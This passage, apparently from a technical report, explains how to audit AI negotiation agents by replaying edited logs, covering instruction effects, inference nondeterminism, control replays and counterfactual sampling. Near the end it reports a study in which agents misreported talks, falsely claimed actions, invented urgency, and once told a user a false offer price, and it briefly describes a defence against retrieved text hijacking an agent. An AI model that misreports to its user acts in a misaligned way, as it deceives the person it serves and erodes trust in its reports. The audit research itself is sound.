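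Project Swap also separates bad bargaining from missing information. Participants ranked ten books, and the agents' own rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their users. A slope of 1 therefore shows only that the delegate follows the number it has, which may be wrong.

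### Instructions about patience

The supply-chain study by Liang and Xu seems to point the other way, since the patience written into the prompt had the strongest effect on how buyer and seller split the gains. The prompt expressed patience as a discount factor for each side. When the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, buyers got 40% of the gains on average. With the numbers reversed, they got 71%. Economic theory predicts a much larger swing, from about 13% to 91%. The buyers' share therefore moved in the predicted direction but only about two-fifths as far, and all nine models pulled the split towards equality. This resembles a slope between 0 and 1, where the instructions and the model's own tendencies both affect the result.

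Patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the study's main factors explained, but those factors together explained 15% of all the variation in the buyer's share. They did not include the company that made the model. When each model bargained against itself, buyers averaged 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The 30-point gap between OpenAI's and Alibaba's models is about as large as the effect of patience. When the researchers paired models from different companies, patience had a larger effect (about 35 percentage points) than swapping which model was the seller (7 to 18 points).

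Liang and Xu also told each agent both discount factors, so changing the buyer's patience changed the seller's prompt too. A seller who knows that the buyer is in a hurry can hold out for a higher price. Editing the bicycle user's instructions to say that the user needs the bicycle tonight changes only the delegate's prompt, so the seller learns about the deadline only if the delegate reveals it.

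Telling the model that the user is more patient also doesn't always help the user. When Liang and Xu assumed that the user's real discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more as buyers if the prompt gave a lower factor, meaning less patience, although in theory a patient buyer gets a better deal. An investigator therefore can't assume which way an edit about urgency will move the outcome, or that the effect will be the same for every model.

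### Whether the results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once one separates the kinds of instruction.

| Instruction | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain aggressively | Anthropic, Project Deal | No significant effect on prices after accounting for asking prices |
| Asking price | Anthropic, Project Deal | Aggressive sellers asked about $26 more and got about $6 more |
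| Budget | Zhu and colleagues | Final price moved by less than 23 cents per dollar |
| Stated patience of both sides | Liang and Xu | Buyer's share of the gains ranged from 40% to 71% |

A model can calculate with a number that enters the payoff formula, but when told to "negotiate hard" it has to decide how hard. An instruction can also settle a decision outright. In one negotiation from *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a delegate accepted the other side's demand for $43 of a $100 pot because its user had told it to accept that demand if the other side held firm. Changing the $43 in the instruction would probably move the delegate's threshold by the same amount.

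According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), outcomes in an experiment by Imas and colleagues varied more when agents bargained from prompts written by people than when people bargained themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is in some tension with this. But the experiments varied different things, since Imas and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the people writing the prompts. A freely written prompt may contain a limit, a target and a tactic as well as a tone, so the variation in outcomes can't be attributed to style.

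Whether the model or the instructions matter more also depends on how much the experimenter varies each. Suppose a delegate's slope is 0.45. If two users' limits differ by $2, the delegate's thresholds for them will differ by $0.90, and switching to another model could easily have a bigger effect. If the limits differ by $40, the thresholds will differ by $18, and the instructions may well matter more. The slope is the same in both cases, so it describes the delegate better than a statement that the model mattered more.

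### One instruction in one log, or a whole market again

Project Deal and Project Swap ran whole markets. Running a market again with new instructions shows what users would get on average. That average reflects any changes in whom their agents deal with, what they ask for first and whether they reach a deal. Editing an instruction in round 3 of the bicycle log shows whether the delegate would have answered that one offer differently after the same earlier rounds.

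In Project Deal, an Opus agent asked $60 for a ruby, several buyers competed, and it sold for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Much of the gap came from the first asking price and the competition that followed. Replaying only Haiku's last decision with Opus in its place would start after the $40 asking price and could miss most of this. Anthropic similarly notes that its price estimates could overstate the models' effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

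A replay can also reveal a change in a delegate's rule that average market prices don't show. Suppose an instruction to bargain hard lowers the bicycle delegate's round 4 threshold to $76, so it refuses the $80 it originally accepted. Some sellers would then come down to $75, while others would sell to someone else, and the user might buy another bicycle for $85. Over many runs, the average price could stay close to $80 even though the instruction changed the delegate's rule considerably.

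Someone choosing a delegate mainly needs the market result, because it includes everything that affects what they pay, but a user who wants to know why the delegate refused $90 needs the edited log. The slope from that log may not apply to other negotiations, so a company that wants to know how its delegate generally treats limits should run the test on a random sample of logs and report how much the slopes vary.

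## Whether a replay isolates the effect of a change

Suppose an investigator edits the bicycle seller's round 3 message to add that another buyer is coming at six. The delegate refused in the original talks and accepts in the replay. The addition may be the reason, but the delegate might also have accepted on a second run with nothing changed. The replay may also differ from the original in ways the investigator didn't intend, such as by using a newer version of the model.

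### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. In practice, the same prompt often gets different replies even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token and the replies should be identical.

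Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a blog post from September 2025, traces most of the variation to how servers group requests. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds each request's numbers. The delegate's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

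These tiny rounding differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in Queens and 8 in New York City. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

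The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version, which also lets users set a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, for each request. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed removes only the randomness of sampling, and that an exact repeat also requires calculations that don't depend on the batch. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several other systems that make language models repeatable, including LLM-42, which generates text the fast way, checks it against the standard result, and goes back if the two differ. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), LLM-42's overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need an exact repeat, so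 it would suit a provider that only needs its negotiation decisions to be repeatable.

Without such a system, the close decisions vary most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities near 0 or 1 shift negligibly between runs, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 shift significantly. On the curve fitted to the bicycle delegate's round 3 replays, the acceptance rate is in that middle range for prices from about $77 to $85. If the delegate gives its decision as a single token, rounding can change its answer to an $81 offer but not to a $40 one.

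Runs of a delegate that reasons before it answers can also diverge much earlier. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0 that shared their first 93 tokens. They then made different first tool calls, and only one completed the task.

### Control replays and shared histories

To allow for chance variation, an investigator should compare the edited replays with control replays instead of with the log.

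*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that rank possible rare diseases for 624 patients. The researchers reran the system with one agent removed at a time. The removed agents start work only after the ranking is finished, so removing them can't affect it. But in one comparison the result changed for 57 patients, because each rerun had produced a new ranking. Anyone who didn't know the order of the steps might have attributed those changes to the agent's removal.

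The Werewolf experiment by Li and colleagues is a good model for negotiation replays. They replayed days from saved games with one player's statements reworded. For each of 289 pairs of a day and a speaker, they ran each kind of rewording once or twice, along with two controls. The edited and control replays used the same stored model replies until the speaker's first reworded statement, so they couldn't differ before the edit. After that, every reply was newly generated.

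In the controls, where the wording hadn't changed, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. Simpler language raised that share by 2.1 percentage points and richer language by 1.8, but chance could explain both increases. When Li and colleagues compared each style with a neutral paraphrase, the differences were about 4 points, but neither remained significant after they corrected for running 15 tests. None of the four politeness settings had a clear effect on votes. Someone who compared the reworded games only with the originals would have seen about 16% of votes change and might have attributed all of those changes to the wording.

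Controls don't help if the edit itself changes too much. Two researchers checked a small sample of the politeness rewrites, and both judged the meaning intact in only 63% of them. Indirect hints were the worst, and Li and colleagues dropped them from the experiment.

An investigator can also use controls to test the delegate's own moves. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), language models try to repair another agent's failed run in a simulated back office by replacing one of its actions. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after replaying the agent's original action, with five runs of each. This removes successes the agent would have had anyway on a second attempt. To find out whether the bicycle delegate should have offered $80 instead of $75 in round 3, an investigator would likewise continue the talks many times from each offer.

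Canale and Soulis also discarded runs whose outcome was unstable. They kept a failure only if the agent succeeded in at most 20% of unedited restarts, and a success only if it succeeded in at least 80%. This left 103 of 143 runs. The filter makes sense for a benchmark, but an audit that used it would throw out the close decisions, which people are most likely to dispute. An audit would do better to keep them and run more replays.

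Detecting an effect can require many replays. Suppose the delegate accepts $81 in 10 of 20 controls and in 14 of 20 replays with the added line about another buyer. The difference is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval is about −10 to +50. With 200 replays of each and the same rates, the interval is about 11 to 29, and the investigator can conclude that the line makes acceptance more likely.

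### What the delegate would do, and what it would have done

That conclusion is about the delegate's tendencies. A user may instead want to know whether the delegate would have accepted in the actual talks if the seller had mentioned the other buyer. Suppose the seller asked $81 in round 3 and the delegate refused. The delegate accepts that price in half of new runs, and in 70% of them when the seller mentions the other buyer. The 70% doesn't answer the user's question, because each new run makes new random draws, and the draws in the actual talks led to a refusal.

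To answer this, one has to keep the original draws and change only the message. The usual way to describe the draws is the *Gumbel-max* method, which chooses the option v with the highest value of

ln P(v) + U(v).

P(v) is the model's probability for the option, and U(v) is a random number drawn separately for each option from the Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, the chance that each option is chosen is exactly P(v). The investigator reuses the same values of U after the edit changes P.

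| | U(accept) | U(refuse) | Scores with original message (accept, refuse) | Scores with added line (accept, refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.49, −0.09: refuses | −0.16, −0.60: accepts |
| Run B | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.19, 0.21: refuses | −0.86, −0.30: refuses |

Both runs refused originally, but the added line would have changed the outcome only in run A. The investigator can tell which kind of run it was if the log contains the draws, and can otherwise still calculate a probability. When there are two options and the draws stay the same, an edit that favours acceptance never turns an acceptance into a refusal. Out of 100 runs, the 20 extra acceptances must therefore all come from the 50 that refused, so the chance that the added line would have changed this refusal is 20/50, or 40%.

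This 40% depends on the delegate's software choosing tokens in this way. If the software instead made fresh random draws whenever the message changed, the acceptance rates would still be 50% and 70%, but the chance of reversing the refusal would be 70%. Ordinary replays can't distinguish the two methods, however many are run, because they only measure the acceptance rates. A provider that wants to be able to work out later whether a change would have reversed a particular refusal has to record its sampling method and seeds.

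### Noise in free text

So far the delegate has chosen between two labels, but a real delegate may write several sentences, with a separate set of draws for each token. Once an edit to the input changes one word of the output, the later draws apply to different sentences. The draw that originally helped select "firm" may now affect a word in a remark about collecting the bicycle.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem, which is that reusing the draws always makes the original token more likely, even if the edit has changed what that token means. Suppose the prompt lists the delegate's options as "1: accept, 2: counter-offer" and the delegate answers "2". If the investigator's edit also reverses the list, reusing the draws favours "2" again, which now means acceptance.

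Their solution is to carry over the meaning of the reply instead of its tokens. The user first chooses an abstraction, meaning a set of categories for replies, such as "holding out" and "ready to settle". The method then has three steps:

1. From the category of the original reply, work out which values of the hidden randomness behind that category are plausible.
2. Apply those values to the edited situation to get a probability for each category there.
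3. Take the replies that the model might write in the edited situation, and give more weight to those that fit the likely categories.

The method needs only samples of the model's replies, so it works without access to the random draws behind them. Averaging its results over every possible value of the hidden randomness gives the model's normal behaviour after the edit, so the method agrees with ordinary replay on average.

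Pona and colleagues tested their method on short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, a small, old model. They altered the model to write about women instead of men and compared the new biographies with the originals. With token-level draws, the most likely profession changed in 40% of cases. With their method, using professions as the categories, it changed in 4%.

This is a test of consistency, since nobody knows what the altered model "would have" written, and a method designed to preserve the profession should do well on it. The answer also depends on how the investigator categorizes the replies. In the bicycle case, the method carries over the delegate's stubbornness if replies are sorted by whether they hold out, but if they are sorted by politeness, it carries over the tone and the investigator may learn nothing about price.

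### Asking about a different instruction

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies the same idea to a user who wonders what would have happened with different instructions. The agent, a small Llama model, configures a mobile phone network from an operator's request and reports the resulting speeds and delays. Chance affects the outcome through both the model and the network.

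The method reuses the model's recorded random draws with the new request. The random network conditions were not recorded, so the researchers train a neural network on a simulator to estimate which conditions could have produced the observed speeds and delays. They then run the simulator under those conditions with the agent's new configuration.

They compared the results with what the network would actually have done, which they could check because their "real" network was itself a detailed computer model that they could rerun with the same seed. Over 100 test cases, the simplified simulator, set to the right conditions, had an average error of 0.15 for speeds. Running the new request on the real network with fresh random conditions gave an error of 0.28, so the simulator was more accurate about the original episode.

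They also produce sets of possible reports, with a guarantee that a set will usually contain one close to the truth. To calibrate the sets, they need past cases in which they know the true answer.

In the bicycle negotiation, the seller takes the place of the network. An investigator would have to estimate from four prices and a few messages how eager the seller was to sell, then simulate how the seller would have answered a delegate with different instructions. The investigator could not rerun a human seller with the same seed to check the simulation or calibrate the guarantee. The method is much more practical if the seller is an AI agent whose log includes its random draws.

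### When the talks diverge

Isolating the effect of a change gets harder as the replay continues past the delegate's next move. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers took an agent that navigates websites, removed the option it had chosen from its list, and ran it again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and edited runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it had reached shared about half their words. Removing the chosen option forces the agent onto another path, so a milder edit may cause less divergence. But in a negotiation, even a small change in one offer can change every price that follows.

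Suppose the investigator lowers the seller's round 2 price in the bicycle log from $98 to $88, and the delegate responds with $72 instead of $68. The recorded seller still asks $90 in round 3, which now looks like a price increase. If the delegate hardens its position in response, the investigator could mistake this for an effect of the lower price in round 2.

A simulated seller avoids the contradiction, but its rules partly determine the result. The table shows the final price with three simple sellers. In each case, the delegate strictly follows the invented rule from earlier, accepting up to $69 plus $4 for each round, except that in round 5 it accepts any price within its $100 limit.

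| Simulated seller's rule after round 2 | Final price, round 2 edited to $88 | Final price, round 2 left at $98 | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the price by $8 and then $10, as in the log | $80 | $80 | none |
| Cuts the price by as much as the delegate last raised its offer | $76 | $83 | −$7 |
| Cuts the price by $2 each round | $84 | $92 | −$8 |

The control replays have to use the same simulated seller as the edited replays. The real talks ended at $80, and the edited replay with the third seller ended at $84. Comparing those two results would suggest that the lower round 2 price cost the user $4, but they differ in both the seller and the seller's price. With the same simulated seller in both replays, the edit saves the user $8.

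Even a fair comparison gives three different answers here. The investigator could report the range, or prefer the first seller, whose unedited talks come closest to the log. But that seller copies the log's price cuts exactly, so its perfect match is little evidence of how a real seller would respond to a different delegate.

### Separating the user's influence from the seller's

A delegate's decision depends on both its user's instructions and the seller's messages, and editing one at a time may not show how the two combine. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-by-two design to detect when retrieved text, such as an email, takes control of an agent. Before each important action, the system restores the agent's state and runs it with the user's request either kept or replaced by a fixed test question, and with the retrieved text either kept or stripped of apparent commands.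 These runs carry out no real actions.

In the bicycle case, suppose the user writes in the instructions that they need the bicycle tonight, and the seller adds in a message that another buyer is coming at six. The delegate accepts $90. The investigator replays four versions of the round, 100 times each. The acceptance rates below are invented.

| | Seller mentions another buyer | Seller gives only the price |
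|---|---|---|
| User needs the bicycle tonight | 62% | 6% |
| User gives no deadline | 8% | 4% |

Removing the seller's remark lowers acceptance by 56 points, and removing the user's deadline lowers it by 54. Someone who made only these two edits might credit each with nearly the whole decision, but the drops total 110 points and acceptance started at only 62%, so they can't be separate effects. The fourth version, with both removed, shows that the remark adds only 4 points when the user has no deadline, so the delegate accepts mainly because the two occur together. That combination seems a sensible reason to pay more. If the remark had raised acceptance to about 60% with or without the deadline, the seller's message would have determined the decision regardless of what the user wanted.

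The investigator needs to choose the replacement text carefully. Deleting the user's instructions would remove both the $100 limit and the deadline, so the investigator couldn't tell which had mattered.

### Spending a limited number of replays

Replaying four versions of the input 100 times each takes 400 replays for a single decision, so an auditor with thousands of logs has to choose which decisions to replay.

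The method of Meng and colleagues, which predicts every decision's value and corrects the predictions with a random set of replays, includes a rule for this. The chance of replaying a decision is proportional to

√(importance × expected squared prediction error / cost).

A decision with four times the expected squared error is therefore twice as likely to be replayed, and one that costs four times as much to replay is half as likely. Every decision has at least a minimum chance of being replayed. Meng and colleagues were training an agent, so they measured a decision's importance by how strongly it would affect the agent's training. An auditor might use the amount of money at stake.

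Choosing decisions uniformly at random gave slightly more accurate values overall than this rule, with a typical error of 0.065 compared with 0.067, but the rule reduced the squared error in the training signal by 7%. An auditor should therefore decide what the replays are for before choosing which decisions to replay.

Their formula for the variance of a corrected value is also useful:

variance = σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)².

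Here σ² is the variance of the replay result, q is the chance of a replay, d is the prediction and Δ is the true value. For a close decision with a true acceptance rate of 0.5, a prediction of 0.4 and one replay in a random tenth of cases, the first term is 2.5 and the second is 0.09, so even a perfect prediction would barely reduce the total. Running ten replays in each chosen case reduces the total to 0.34, while running one replay in every case uses the same number of replays and reduces it to 0.25. Running one replay in each of many cases is therefore a better way to measure averages over many negotiations than running many replays in a few cases.

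Meng and colleagues also share random draws between the two branches of a comparison. In the earlier example, where an added line raises acceptance from 50% to 70%, the difference between two independent replays has a variance of 0.46. With shared Gumbel draws, the two replays differ in only 20% of pairs and the variance is 0.16, so the investigator needs about a third as many pairs for the same precision. The reduction will be smaller in longer replies, because once the texts differ, the shared draws no longer apply to the same choices.

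Prediction alone may be enough for a first pass. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) predicts which steps in a run matter without replaying any, but reports that replay is more accurate once the budget is large enough.

### Hidden state

A control replay measures chance variation under the replay's conditions. It can't show on its own that those conditions match those of the original talks.

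Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested whether replays reproduce the original runs, using 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment in which agents operate simulated phone and web apps. They reran the code the agents had written without calling a language model, so variation in the model's output could not affect the results. With the recorded settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

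Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25, the printed text differed only because login credentials had different expiry times, and at least 24 of those runs still ended with the right database changes and test results. But a live agent might react to the changed text. Four other runs printed the same output and got the same test results as the originals but left different data behind.

Two reconstructions can match on every check and still differ. In one case, Liu and Lu made the same password-reset request in two such reconstructions. Both returned the same response but stored different data, including different reset codes, because their random-number generators were at different points.

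When a delegate's only memory is the text of its prompt, much less of its state is hidden from the investigator. But if the bicycle delegate also uses a shopping account or a program that compares listings, the investigator needs to restore those as well, and may not be able to tell from the transcript alone whether the restored versions match the originals.

### The absent user

The original talks may also have included a user following along. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, an October 2026 study of seven negotiation games and eight models, each agent either bargained alone, with its user's preferences written into its prompt, or worked with a simulated user who held the preferences, answered the agent's questions and had to approve the deal.

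Across 11,200 runs, agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. In the game where the agents bargained over a bicycle, the gain was 12.4%. Agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and mostly conceded in smaller steps. They presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17% of runs, compared with 3% for agents without a user. The effect depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 earned only 1.7% more with a user, which could be chance.

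The gain disappeared when the user sent only passive replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and was 7.0% when the user gave real answers before the talks and passive ones afterwards. So the higher earnings seem to come from what users say. Some other behaviour changed even with a passive user. Agents misreported the talks, falsely claimed to have done something or invented urgency in 8.6% of runs with a passive user and 14.3% with an active one.

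If the bicycle delegate consulted its user during the original talks, replaying it with only the initial instructions may measure a different concession strategy. The replay should include the recorded consultations and still let the delegate consult. But after an edit, the delegate may ask a question that the user never answered. Giving a stock reply creates something like the passive condition, and simulating the user adds assumptions, as simulating the seller does.

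The consultations can also contain errors. In one of the study's examples, an agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. An investigator should therefore take prices from the messages between buyer and seller, and treat the agent's reports to its user as another input that may have affected the outcome.

### Changed and retired models

The most basic condition is that the replay uses the same model as the original negotiation. Providers update their models and the systems that run them, sometimes without changing the name. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time and supplies a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of graphics chips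 can also significantly change a model's responses. Even with Thinking Machines Lab's calculations, identical output is guaranteed only on the same hardware and software.

The bicycle log alone is a poor check for such changes. Suppose an update lowers the delegate's round 3 threshold from $81 to $76. The delegate's acceptance rate at $90 falls from about 4% to 1%, so it still refuses in almost every control replay, just as it did in the log. The change would be obvious at $81, where acceptance falls from 50% to about 15%, but the log contains no decision at that price. A provider could solve this by running a small grid of control replays soon after each important deal and storing the results. Investigators could later repeat the grid to see whether the delegate's behavior has changed.

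If the grid no longer matches, or the provider has retired the model, the investigator can still run edited and control replays on the current version. The difference between them measures the effect of the edit on that version. The result may not apply to the delegate that made the deal, since models from the same family can put very different values on the same goods, as Kireyev found with hotel rooms. If a model has downloadable weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it years later. For other models, only the provider can keep the old version running, so a user who expects a dispute has to ask for replays before the provider retires the model.
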